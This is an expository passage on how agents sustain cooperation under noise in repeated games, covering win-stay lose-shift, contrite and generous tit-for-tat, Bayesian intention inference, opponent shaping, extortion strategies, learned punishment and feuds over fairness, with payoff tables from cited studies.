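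Win-stay lose-shift repairs errors differently. When two players use it and A defects by accident, A earns 5 and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch, and cooperation resumes two rounds after the accident. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, ran evolutionary simulations with a wide mix of probabilistic strategies and reported that this one, which they called Pavlov, was unexpectedly successful. It also exploits unconditional cooperators, because if it defects against one by accident, it earns 5 and keeps defecting. This prevents unconditional cooperators from becoming common enough for defectors to spread by exploiting them.

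A third repair is contrition, in which an agent that has defected by accident accepts its partner's retaliation without hitting back. In the example above, A would cooperate in round 3 while B defects, and both would cooperate in round 4. An agent playing contrite tit-for-tat doesn't have to guess its partner's intentions. It only has to know that its own defection was an accident, which it does under execution noise because it knows which move it meant to make. Contrition doesn't help if B misread A's move, because then neither agent thinks it is at fault.

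The next table compares the repairs. *The Trembling Hand Approach to Automata in Iterated Games* (El Seidy, Arafat and Taha, 2013) describes the method for strategies that look back one round. It adjusts each strategy's probabilities of cooperating to include errors, calculates how often each outcome follows each possible outcome of the previous round, and weights the payoffs by how often they occur in the long run. Contrite tit-for-tat also needs a record of who is at fault. The middle columns give the average payoff to each agent when both use the same strategy. The last column gives the average payoff to an agent that always defects against that strategy when there are no errors.

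| Strategy | 1% errors | 10% errors | Constant defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1.03 | 1.29 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.60 | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 2.97 | 2.74 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 2.81 | 1 |

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov (win-stay lose-shift) through tournaments, simulated evolution and theoretical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective among players that had not adapted to noise. Among players that had, contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even better, without the risk of exploitation. They judged Pavlov "not robust", which seems to clash with its success in the 1993 simulations. The payoffs explain part of the difference. A partner that defects twice in a row against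 Pavlov earns 5 and then 1 before cooperation resumes, compared with 3 and 3 for cooperating. The totals are equal, so a self-interested learner that discounts future rewards has a reason to defect, because it gets the larger payoff first.

All of these rules treat the partner's deliberate and accidental defections alike. Generous tit-for-tat forgives one attack in three and one slip in three.

### Inferring what the partner meant

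An agent could instead try to tell accidents from attacks and forgive only the accidents. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built an agent that does this. In their model, the hidden state is the pair of moves the two agents intend, and the agents observe the pair actually played. At 10% noise, both moves come out as intended in 81% of rounds. Noise flips only the agent's move in 9%, only its partner's in 9%, and both in 1%.

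The agent knows the noise level but has to learn how its partner responds. It starts by treating the possible responses as equally likely, then counts how often the partner seems to intend to cooperate after each kind of round. For comparison, Mahadew and Shock tested a simpler agent that treats the executed moves as the state of the game. This agent cannot represent the possibility that its partner meant to cooperate but slipped. The Q-learners in the previous section had the same limitation because they defined their situation by the moves of the last round.

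The inference itself is Bayes' rule. Let p be the agent's belief, before it sees the partner's move, that the partner intends to cooperate. After it sees a defection, the belief becomes

εp / [εp + (1−ε)(1−p)].

The numerator is the chance that the partner is friendly and slipped, and the second term in the denominator is the chance that the partner is hostile and its move came out as intended. At 10% noise, a prior belief of 0.90 that the partner is friendly falls to 0.09/(0.09+0.09) = 0.50, and a prior of 0.95 falls to about 0.68.

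Each observed defection divides the odds of goodwill by (1−ε)/ε, which is 9 at this noise level, and each observed cooperation multiplies them by 9. A second defection in a row would leave the first agent's belief at 0.10 and the second's at about 0.19. A cooperative move instead would return either belief to its starting value. This holds only if the partner's intention stays the same from one round to the next.

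An agent that judges one move at a time forgives a defection if it still thinks goodwill more likely than not. This requires p > 1−ε, where p is its prior belief in its partner's goodwill and ε is the noise rate. Less noise therefore makes a single defection harder to excuse, because accidents are rarer and hostility becomes a more likely explanation. At 1% noise, a defection would lower a prior of 0.95 to 0.16. But less noise also gives the agent a better chance of forming the high opinion of its partner that forgiveness requires.

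Mahadew and Shock measured their agents' opinions after 500 rounds against copies of themselves. The second column below shows an agent's estimate of the chance of friendly intent after a round in which both had intended to cooperate. The last column applies Bayes' rule to that estimate.

| Noise | Expected goodwill | Needed to forgive one defection | Belief after one defection |
|---|---|---|---|
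| 5% | 0.954 | above 0.95 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.907 | above 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 15% | 0.761 | above 0.85 | 0.36 |

Even where cooperation survived, the agents were only just inclined to forgive.

### Why looking further ahead has mixed effects

The agents in these self-play experiments planned five rounds ahead, and over several rounds there is more evidence to weigh. Mahadew and Shock describe the agent's judgement as a choice between two explanations for the partner's moves over h rounds. In the first, the partner meant to cooperate in every round, and any defections are accidents. In the second, it meant to defect throughout, and any cooperative moves are accidents. The agent gives the first explanation a prior probability of pʰ and the second 1−pʰ. After k observed defections, it should forgive if

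k < ½ × [h + ln(pʰ/(1−pʰ)) / ln((1−ε)/ε)].

If the two explanations are equally likely at the start, the logarithm of the prior odds is zero and the dividing line is half of the rounds. A favourable prior raises the line and an unfavourable one lowers it. At 10% noise, with p = 0.907 and h = 5, the prior probability of lasting goodwill is 0.614, the right-hand side is about 2.6, and the agent can forgive two defections out of five. At 15% noise, with p = 0.761, the right-hand side drops to about 2.2, so the limit is still two. (An appendix table lists a limit of one for the same inputs, which doesn't match the formula.)

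This rule separates the two explanations well over five rounds. At 15% noise, a partner that always meant to cooperate would defect at most twice 97.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a partner that always meant to defect.

The problem comes from the prior. The probability that goodwill lasts through h rounds is the product of the probabilities that the partner intends to cooperate in each one, so even a small chance of turning hostile in each round makes lasting goodwill unlikely when h is large.

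| Noise | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.954 | 0.868 | 0.790 | 0.624 |
| 10% | 0.907 | 0.746 | 0.614 | 0.377 |
| 15% | 0.761 | 0.441 | 0.255 | 0.065 |

A longer horizon makes the agent better at recognising accidents but less confident that its partner's goodwill will last. Mahadew and Shock place the breaking point where pʰ falls below one half. For a five-round horizon, this happens when p drops below about 0.87. Their agents' p was above that level at 10% noise and below it at 15%.

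The argument relies heavily on allowing only two explanations. A partner whose goodwill doesn't last all five rounds may have turned hostile just once. With p at 0.761 and each round independent, the chance of five hostile intentions in a row is below 0.1%, yet the two-way test gives that explanation a prior of about 75%. Mahadew and Shock defend the simplification by arguing that play in this game tends towards lasting cooperation or lasting defection. They also calculated the forgiveness limit with all the mixed cases included. It never differed from the simple limit by more than one defection, and the two were identical at the noise levels where cooperation lasted. The limit therefore seems sound, but a low pʰ is weaker evidence of hostility than the label suggests.

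### What happened in play

In the main experiments, Mahadew and Shock ran both types of agent for 5,000 rounds, with 30 random seeds for each condition. They tested six noise levels from 0 to 25%. Each agent played against a copy of itself that learned separately, against tit-for-tat, and against win-stay lose-shift.

Without noise, both types of agent cooperated almost perfectly in self-play. In pairs of intent-inferring agents, both cooperated in 80% of rounds at 5% noise, 60% at 10% and 25% at 15%. These figures count moves after noise has changed some of them, so two agents that always meant to cooperate would both do so in only 90%, 81% and 72% of rounds. Relative to those maximums, cooperation was nearly intact at 5% noise and mostly gone at 15%. The figures are averages over runs that differed widely, because near the noise level where cooperation broke down, some pairs kept cooperating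 and others stopped.

The simpler agents declined more gradually. In shorter tuning runs, with five repetitions of 1,000 rounds, the chosen version of each agent achieved these rates of mutual cooperation in self-play:

| Noise | Infers intentions | Sees only moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 64% |
| 10% | 74% | 57% |
| 15% | 37% | 46% |
| 20% | 13% | 33% |

Inferring intentions helped when accidents were fairly rare, but a pair of agents that couldn't tell an accident from an attack did better when accidents were common. In the longer runs, the two types already performed about equally at 10% noise.

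Against tit-for-tat, the intent-inferring agent kept an advantage until noise reached 25%, where the two types of agent did equally well, and Mahadew and Shock report no sudden collapse. Tit-for-tat always responds to the last move in the same way, so the agent's suspicions cannot change its partner's strategy. It will return any cooperative move that gets through the noise, however badly the agent has treated it before. Cooperation still fell considerably, from about 63% at 10% noise to 38% at 15% in the tuning runs, so the decline differs from the one in self-play more in how it happens than in where it ends.

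Against win-stay lose-shift, mutual cooperation collapsed for both types of agent whenever there was any noise, but the agents' own scores stayed high. They had learned to defect every round, which earns the same score against this strategy as mutual cooperation, while the partner's score alternates between 0 and 1. Inferring the partner's intentions did not make the intent-inferring agent value the partner's score. It also learned to exploit its partner, but more slowly because it began with more confidence in cooperation, and it scored slightly less as a result.

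The advantage of inferring intentions also depended on greed, meaning that an agent could gain by defecting on a cooperator. In a stag hunt, which offers no such gain, the two types of agent did about equally well and neither showed a sudden collapse. Whether a defection was deliberate matters less when the partner has no reason to exploit anyone.

To cooperate often, an agent that knew about hidden intentions also had to value learning. Both agents used active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience in which an agent values an action partly for its expected outcome and partly for what it expects to learn. When Mahadew and Shock removed the value of learning, neither type exceeded 20% mutual cooperation against tit-for-tat, compared with 70% for the full intent-inferring agent at 10% noise. For a brief period around rounds 15 to 25, the full agent could learn much more about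 how its partner responded by cooperating than by defecting. It tried cooperating and found that tit-for-tat cooperated in return. From then on it cooperated about 90% of the time because doing so brought better outcomes.

### How a false suspicion makes itself true

The collapse in self-play starts with a mistaken belief that eventually becomes true. Suppose A and B both intend to cooperate, but noise turns B's move into a defection. At this point, both still intend to cooperate.

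If A's belief in B's goodwill drops below one half, A decides to defect. This step does the damage because the defection is deliberate, even though the suspicion behind it is false. B correctly judges the defection hostile and retaliates, and A then correctly judges the retaliation hostile. Each later inference may also be accurate.

Each feud also lowers A's estimate of how likely B is to keep cooperating, which makes the next feud easier to start. Suppose A has counted 100 rounds that followed mutual cooperation, and B intended to cooperate again in 91 of them. A's estimate is 0.91, just high enough for A to forgive a single defection at 10% noise. If B turns hostile in two more such rounds, the estimate falls to 91 out of 102, or 0.89, and A will no longer forgive the next accidental defection.

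Once the agents have left mutual cooperation, a single friendly move may not bring them back. Mahadew and Shock measured how likely agents thought their partner was to cooperate after each kind of round. At 10% noise, the estimate was 0.87 after the agent cooperated and its partner defected, 0.81 after both defected, and only 0.62 after the agent defected and its partner cooperated. All three are below the 0.90 needed to excuse a defection, so while the feud lasts, an agent that judges one move at a time will treat any defection as deliberate, even an accidental one.

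The agents could still escape a feud by trying a friendly move. They had seen much less of what follows a feud than of what follows cooperation, so they still had a lot to learn from such a move. This pushed them towards cooperation when the expected payoff favoured it least. If the partner reciprocated, both could return to cooperation and their estimates could recover. This works less well as noise rises, because accidents start new feuds more often and each one is harder to forgive.

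This account fits the results, but the measurements don't prove it. The calculated probability of five rounds of goodwill was 0.79, 0.61 and 0.26 at the three noise levels, close to the observed cooperation rates of 80%, 60% and 25%. Mahadew and Shock caution that three points cannot establish the relationship. The agents also learned their estimates from the same games, so a pair that had already fallen into defection by round 500 would have a low estimate whatever the cause.

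### Whether better inference can stop it

If A could infer B's intentions perfectly, the first false suspicion would never arise, as the near-perfect cooperation without noise shows. But once the two are retaliating against each other, better inference would only lead A to believe, correctly, that B now intends to defect. Mahadew and Shock conclude that the spiral of retaliation results from accurate inference by both agents.

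That is only partly right. Each agent assumes that its partner follows a fixed policy, which is false when the partner is also learning. The agents also give old evidence full weight, so a brief feud continues to affect their judgement. A can't represent the possibility that B defects because B thinks A attacked first. An agent that understood this might see that its partner would welcome a return to cooperation. Methods exist for modelling what a partner believes about oneself, but Mahadew and Shock describe the planning they require as intractable. They suggest instead that agents could forget old episodes or watch for changes in their partner's behaviour, but they have tested neither.

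The tests they did run suggest that agents should learn cautiously. In self-play, agents cooperated much more when they revised their model of the partner less often, whereas planning more than three rounds ahead made little difference. In the tuning runs at 10% noise, agents that planned five rounds ahead and revised after every 5 rounds cooperated mutually in 17% of rounds, compared with 74% for agents that revised after every 50. When an agent revises often, a few accidents in a row can make its model of the partner less favorable. *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in a Competitive Environment with Noise* (Kraines and Kraines, 1995) reports a similar result for a different kind of learner. Mutants that learned much faster than the rest of a Pavlov population tended to overreact and could not take over the population, although slower learners couldn't either.

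The agents' starting assumptions mattered even more at high noise. Mahadew and Shock repeated the self-play experiment with agents that initially expected their partner to return cooperation. The next table compares these agents' payoffs per round with those of the original agents and two calculated benchmarks: a pair playing generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/3, and a pair that always intends to cooperate.

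| Pair | 5% noise | 10% noise | 15% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers intentions, no initial expectation | 2.84 | 2.69 | 2.11 |
| Infers intentions, expects reciprocity | 2.91 | 2.87 | 2.81 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.86 | 2.74 | 2.64 |
| Always intends to cooperate | 2.95 | 2.89 | 2.83 |

The agents that expected reciprocity came close to the maximum even at 15% noise, so this much noise doesn't make collapse inevitable. As with the learners in the previous section, the outcome depends on where learning starts. Agents that initially expected defection did no worse for it at 5% noise, but at 15% noise they reached mutual cooperation in only 14% of rounds.

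Generous tit-for-tat did about as well as the original agents at the two lower noise levels and much better at 15%, even though it has no model of its partner. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the intent-inferring agents' scores include the period when they were learning to play. Still, unlike the intent-inferring agents, generous tit-for-tat cooperates after one defection in three even when its partner really is hostile, so it can end a feud after both sides' suspicions have come true.

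Inferring intentions may also help less than the experiments suggest. The intent-inferring agent knew the exact noise level, and the simpler agent did not. Mahadew and Shock note that giving the simpler agent starting assumptions that reflect the noise recovers much of the advantage, though it distorts learning. A real agent would have to estimate how often accidents happen, and an underestimate would make it too quick to distrust its partners. If the true rate were 10% but the agent believed it was 1%, a single slip would lower its estimate of the probability that a partner means well from 0.95 to 0.16, instead of to the correct 0.68.

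A partner that defects on purpose could exploit an agent that starts out trusting. Mahadew and Shock tested the expectation of reciprocity only between copies of the same agent, so they did not measure how much such a partner could gain before the agent stopped expecting reciprocity.

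## When agents learn to punish

If an agent always cooperates, its partner can defect and earn 5 per round instead of 3, with no later loss. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, tested this in a version of the prisoner's dilemma with T lowered from 5 to 4. They paired an agent trained only to cooperate with a selfish learner that used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. By the end of training, the cooperator earned about 0.7 per round and the selfish learner about 3.7.

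Retaliation can remove the incentive to defect, as grim trigger does between patient players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex game, an agent must work out which of its partner's actions count as defections and how long to punish them. Its partner may also mistake the punishment for an attack.

### Learned tit-for-tat

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built an early agent of this kind at Facebook. Their main test was a game called Coins, in which two players move about a 5×5 board and collect coins in either player's colour. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both take every coin they can reach, each can expect about zero points.

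The researchers trained two policies in self-play. Agents that learned from their own reward grabbed every coin, while agents that learned from the sum of both rewards took only their own colour. The finished agent has both policies and starts with the cooperative one. At each step it goes through this routine:

1. It compares its partner's action with the one that the cooperative policy would have chosen.
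2. If they differ, it simulates the rest of the game many times from each of the two actions, with both players cooperating afterwards. The average difference in the partner's reward is the partner's gain from deviating.
3. It adds this gain to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for k steps.
4. It chooses k by simulation, so that the partner loses more than it gained, and then returns to cooperation.

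In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a partner that defects on a cooperator gains 2 points, then earns 2 less in each round of mutual defection than it would from cooperation. One round of punishment would only cancel the gain, so the number of punishment rounds, k, must be at least 2. With k = 2, a partner that always defects would earn 5, 1, 1 in a repeating cycle, averaging 2.33 per round to the agent's 0.67. Longer punishments protect the agent better but do more damage when it has misjudged its partner.

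The next table gives the results for Coins. The middle column compares a strategy's payoff against a selfish player with what a selfish player would earn in its place. The last column shows how much better a partner does by always cooperating with the strategy than by playing selfishly.

| Strategy | Payoff against a copy | Relative payoff against a selfish player | Partner's gain from cooperating |
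|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Switching agent | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only the switching agent made cooperation the more rewarding choice for its partner. The grim trigger agent turned permanently selfish as soon as its partner's action differed from the one it expected. Cooperative players can take different routes to the same coin, so the grim trigger agent mistook harmless differences for defection. The switching agent avoided this mistake because it judged actions by what its partner gained from them.

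Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained new selfish learners against fixed partners. The learners learned to exploit the unconditional cooperator but to cooperate with the switching agent, and in the second case both players earned more than two selfish players would. The switching agent needed to know its partner's rewards. Its designers also had to define cooperation, and they defined it as maximising the sum of the two payoffs. They acknowledged that this definition would not settle how to divide the gains in less symmetric games.

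### Shaping what the partner learns

In the same year, Foerster and colleagues tried to get reciprocity from the learning rule itself, without building it into the agent. Their method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), is the original form of opponent shaping. Where a naive learner improves its payoff against its partner's current policy, a LOLA agent does so against the policy its partner will have after one more learning step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers in the agent's and partner's policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. The agent's update is

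change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Here ∇₁ means the slope with respect to the agent's policy and ∇₂ the slope with respect to the partner's. The agent's step size is δ, and η is the partner's assumed step size. The term δ∇₁V₁ is the naive learner's whole update. In the added term, ∇₂V₁ gives a direction of change in the partner's policy that would raise the agent's payoff, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the agent's policy would alter the direction in which the partner learns. Their product moves the agent towards policies that teach its partner to behave in ways that benefit the agent.

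The choice between grim trigger and always defect shows the effect in numbers. Let p and q be the probabilities that the agent and its partner pick grim trigger. At γ = 0.6, the agent's ordinary slope is 2q − 1 and its partner's is 2p − 1, so raising p increases the partner's slope at a rate of 2. The agent's payoff rises with q at a rate of 4 + 2p. With η = 0.1, the correction to the agent's slope is therefore

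0.1 × (4 + 2p) × 2 = 0.8 + 0.4p.

If both probabilities start at 0.4, two naive learners have a slope of −0.2 and move towards defection. The correction adds 0.96, which makes the slope positive, so two LOLA agents move towards cooperation. For pairs that start with equal probabilities, the correction lowers the threshold for reaching cooperation from 0.5 to about 0.08. At p = q = 0 the corrected slope is still −0.2, so a pair that always defects will keep defecting unless η is larger.

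The correction has the opposite effect if the agents have no memory. A partner's slope is then −(1+p), which becomes steeper as the agent cooperates more, because a more cooperative agent is more tempting to exploit. The correction, −η(4−p), speeds up the fall into mutual defection. Anticipating the partner's learning helps only if the agent's policy can make the partner's reward depend on how the partner behaves.

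Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on policies that depend on the last round, with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0% and earned −1.06 per round, compared with 20.8% and −1.98 for naive pairs. In the Coin Game (also called Coins), about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate their partner's policy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters.

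In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 against a naive learner, which earned −1.54. Both scores were better than those of two naive learners playing each other. Two LOLA agents did better still, at −1.04 each. An agent that modelled its partner as a LOLA learner and tried to shape that learning earned only −1.17 against a LOLA agent.

### Extortion

An agent that can shape its partner's behaviour can use this to take a larger share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a fixed relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever its partner does. An extortioner sets its own surplus over P, the payoff for mutual defection, at a multiple χ of its partner's:

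extortioner's payoff − P = χ × (partner's payoff − P).

A formula in *Outlearning extortioners* gives strategies that enforce this. For χ = 3, one of them cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD, with the extortioner's own move first. Against a partner that always cooperates, only CC and DC occur. The long-run share of CC rounds, x, must satisfy

x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1−x),

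which gives x = 7/11. The extortioner averages (7×3 + 4×5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and its partner averages 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses over 1 are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of 3.

The partner can hold the extortioner to 1 point by always defecting, but then it earns only 1 itself. It does best by cooperating fully, even though the extortioner gains three points for each additional point the partner gains. Press and Dyson write that the best response of a player that evolves towards higher payoffs is "to accede to the extortion".

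People also give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the games were long enough and people knew their opponent was a computer, the extortionate program outscored a generous one. More than half of the extortioners averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

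Two fixed extortioners do badly against each other. If both use a factor of 3, each player's surplus must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. Each player then earns 1, the same as two constant defectors. Agents that can extort a partner but also adapt to the partner's pressure can do better.

### Mutual extortion among agents that adapt

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google studied such agents using sequence models, networks that choose each move from the full history of the current game. These networks can learn in context, meaning they adapt their behaviour during a game while their weights stay fixed. Training changes the weights more slowly, over many games.

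Each agent played repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, half against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy had randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent could tell which kind of partner it had only from the partner's moves. Weis and colleagues tried both a standard learning algorithm and a new one, in which the network predicts the course of the game and simulates the results of each possible move. Both algorithms led to mutual cooperation.

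The researchers then trained agents in stages to find out why:

- An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and move towards the best reply.
- When the researchers froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned extortion. It made cooperation the adaptive agent's best available reply while taking a larger share of the reward.
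- When two trained extortioners played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation within the game. Further training reinforced this, and both became more cooperative.

The last result differs from the calculation for two fixed extortioners because these agents kept adapting. Each could give way when the other made defection unprofitable, which a fixed extortioner cannot do however much it loses.

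Agents ended in mutual defection when they trained only with another learning agent, and also when they were told what kind of partner they had. The second result is stronger evidence that inferring the partner's strategy mattered, because those agents still trained with varied partners. The agents that trained only with another learning agent also missed an earlier stage of training on example games, so either change could have contributed to their defection.

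The agents in this study cooperated because each was open to extortion. This vulnerability helps when both agents can apply pressure and both can yield, but an adaptive agent paired with one that only applies pressure is exploited, as the frozen agent was. The study covers only two players in one simple game, so it is not yet clear how well the mechanism carries over to language models that learn in context.

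### Fines that depend on harm

In the plain prisoner's dilemma, an agent can punish its partner only by defecting. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that lets an agent punish without defecting. The agent can fine another, giving up some of its own reward to do so, while both continue with the game.

To decide which actions to fine, each agent trains a second network, the defection predictor, which assigns a probability to each action the partner could take in a given situation. Training pushes the predictor to favour actions that leave the agent with little reward, but also to spread its probabilities widely. The agent counts an action as a defection if its probability exceeds an even share (20% with five possible actions). After training the predictor, Tang and colleagues keep it unchanged while the agents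 learn to play.

The label therefore depends on harm to the agent, not on the partner's intentions. If noise turned a cooperative move into a harmful one, the agent would treat it like a deliberate attack. The standard is also relative, because whenever the predictor's probabilities differ at all, at least one action exceeds an even share and counts as a defection, however mild the harm.

The fine rises with the action's probability. In a public goods game, where players choose how much to put into a shared pot, players who contributed nothing received the full fine. Those who contributed 0.1 out of a possible 1 received 79% of the full fine, those who contributed 0.2 received 70%, and those who contributed everything were not fined.

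The agent punishes less often when punishment has not worked. It starts by fining every defection and compares the partner's defection rate across successive periods. A period counts as a failure if defection remains common and has not fallen, or has barely moved from its past average. If six of nine periods have been failures, the agent fines the next defection with a probability of one third.

Tang and colleagues calculated how large a fine must be in a five-player game where the pot triples before the players share it equally. A player who contributes 1 gets 0.6 of it back, for a net loss of 0.4. If the other four each fine a non-contributor more than 0.1, contributing is the better choice. In simulations, a maximum fine of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation even when imposing it cost the punisher 1.4. A fine of 0.2 worked only when imposing it cost 0.4 or less.

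They also ran four more complex games with between 2 and 12 agents, and removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table shows the total reward from each game itself, excluding fines and the reward agents lose by imposing them.

| Game | Full method | Untrained predictor | Fines every defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift (shared clearing of snow) | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
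| Stag hunt | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Fines did little good when an untrained predictor chose which actions to fine, so most of the benefit came from punishing the right actions. Adjusting how often the agent issued fines made almost no difference when it played with copies of itself, because the copies soon stopped defecting. The adjustment did matter with a partner programmed always to defect, as the agent gradually stopped wasting reward on fines even though its partner kept defecting.

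A fixed rule imposes the fines and reduces the punisher's reward. Because the agents don't choose whether to punish, the results don't explain why a selfish agent would give up reward to punish anyone. The rule also prevents one kind of feud. A fine is not a move in the game, so the partner's predictor cannot label it a defection and trigger a fine in return.

A competing method gave agents a bonus for punishing. In the Coin Game, two such agents ended up punishing every action to earn the bonus and never learned to collect coins.

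### Punishing without seeing the partner's reward

In October 2026, Morri and colleagues introduced Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, a method that uses the agent's own reward but not its partner's. The agent still sees the full state of the game and its partner's actions. Like a Q-learner, it estimates the future reward each combination of moves will bring. It also predicts how its partner will respond to each of its own moves, and then estimates what it would earn in the partner's place.

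The agent gets a cooperative policy by adding this estimate to its own payoff, and a hostile policy by subtracting it. Suppose the agent expects its partner to cooperate, gives both payoffs equal weight and considers only the current round. Under the cooperative policy, cooperation is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defection is worth 5 + 0 = 5. Under the hostile policy, cooperation is worth 3 − 3 = 0 and defection is worth 5 − 0 = 5.

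The agent starts with the cooperative policy. After each step, it compares the value it got from its partner's action with the value it would have expected if its partner had followed the agent's own cooperative policy. It keeps a running total of the shortfall, which better outcomes can reduce but never below zero. If the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and returns to cooperation. The agent punishes its partner in response to its own losses, unlike Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, which responds to its partner's gains.

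Switching raised joint reward against the selfish PPO learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the switching agent and the PPO learner together earned 5.99 per round out of a possible 6, while two PPO learners together earned 2. The result was the same whether the switching agent was fully trained beforehand or learned alongside its partner. In a stag hunt, joint reward rose from 4 to almost the maximum of 8.

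Punishment helped less in CleanUp-Lite, where two agents must clean a river for apples to grow but earn reward only by picking the apples. Each can also zap the other out of action for five rounds. During training against PPO, the switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps, compared with 31,000 for the purely cooperative version. The PPO learner cleaned somewhat more when it faced the switching agent, but the purely cooperative version achieved a higher joint reward, 18 against 16. Results varied so much between runs that this difference may be chance. Zapping a partner also stops it from cleaning, which can reduce the supply of apples for both.

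Swapping roles lets the agent estimate its partner's reward only if the two have the same actions and rank the outcomes in the same order. Morri and colleagues got good results when they gave the players different payoffs that preserved this order. They did not test the method on players who disagree about which cooperative outcome is best.

### Feuds over what is fair

Such a disagreement can start a feud between two agents that both want to cooperate. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) begins with a simple example in which two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and both get nothing if they choose differently.

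| | Partner: Bach | Partner: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the larger total (5 rather than 4), while Stravinsky gives more to the player who gets less (2 rather than 1). An impartial principle supports either choice. But if the agent insists on the larger total and its partner insists on equality, they will go to different concerts every time.

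The researchers then used a version of the Coin Game in which this disagreement can lead to punishment. The players must pick up a "Cooperation coin" together, and both benefit, but one benefits more. Each "Disagreement coin" belongs to one player, who can take it alone. The players' combined reward is largest if they always take the Cooperation coin. Under a principle that also favors equality, the player who benefits less may sometimes take a Disagreement coin to make the rewards more equal.

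Stastny and colleagues trained versions of Lerer and Peysakhovich's switching agent separately on each principle, then paired them. These versions punished by trying to minimise their partner's reward, whereas the original agent tried to maximise its own. In the table below, a score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two principles, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

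| First player | Second player | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Largest total | 0.82 |
| Values equality | Values equality | 0.95 |
| Largest total | Values equality | 0.12 |
| Values equality | Largest total | 0.92 |

The agents did well when they shared a principle, but almost completely failed when the first player wanted the largest total and the second valued equality. The likely reason is that the second player, which gained less from the Cooperation coin, took Disagreement coins as compensation, and the first player treated this as defection. It punished the second player by stopping it from collecting coins. By the second player's standard, this punishment was itself a defection, which called for punishment in return. When the principles were reversed, the second player never claimed compensation, so the dispute did not arise.

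Both agents in such a feud may understand the game and each other's rewards perfectly. They may also have good intentions, in that each follows an impartial principle. More accurate punishment or fewer accidents would not help, because each agent already punishes exactly what it means to.

To address this, the researchers let an agent accept more than one principle. Before punishing, it checks whether its partner's behaviour fits another principle on its list. If so, it picks again from the list instead of retaliating. The pairing that had scored 0.12 scored 0.91 when the first player accepted both principles and 0.69 when only the second did.

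A partner can exploit this flexibility by accepting only the principle that favours it, because an agent that accepts both will end up following the one its partner insists on. In the concert game, a flexible agent paired with a stubborn partner gets 2 instead of 4, and a flexible partner paired with a stubborn agent gets 1 instead of 2. Each does better by yielding than by getting nothing, and better still if the other yields. If the agents accept no principle in common, flexibility doesn't resolve the dispute.

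### What lets punishment end

Limiting punishment to a fixed number of rounds does not by itself stop a feud, even when the agents don't disagree about what is fair. Suppose A and B play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a simple version of the switching rule. Each responds to a defection by defecting for two rounds, and ignores its partner's moves during those rounds. A defects by accident in round 1.

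| Round | A's move | B's move | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D (accident) | C | 5, 0 |
| 2 | C | D | 0, 5 |
| 3 | D | D | 1, 1 |
| 4 | D | C | 5, 0 |
| 5 | C | D | 0, 5 |

B punishes A in rounds 2 and 3. A sees B's round 2 defection as a new offence and punishes it in rounds 3 and 4, and B then punishes A's round 4 defection. This three-round cycle repeats until another accident breaks it. Each agent averages 2 points per round, which is less than a pair of feuding tit-for-tat players get.

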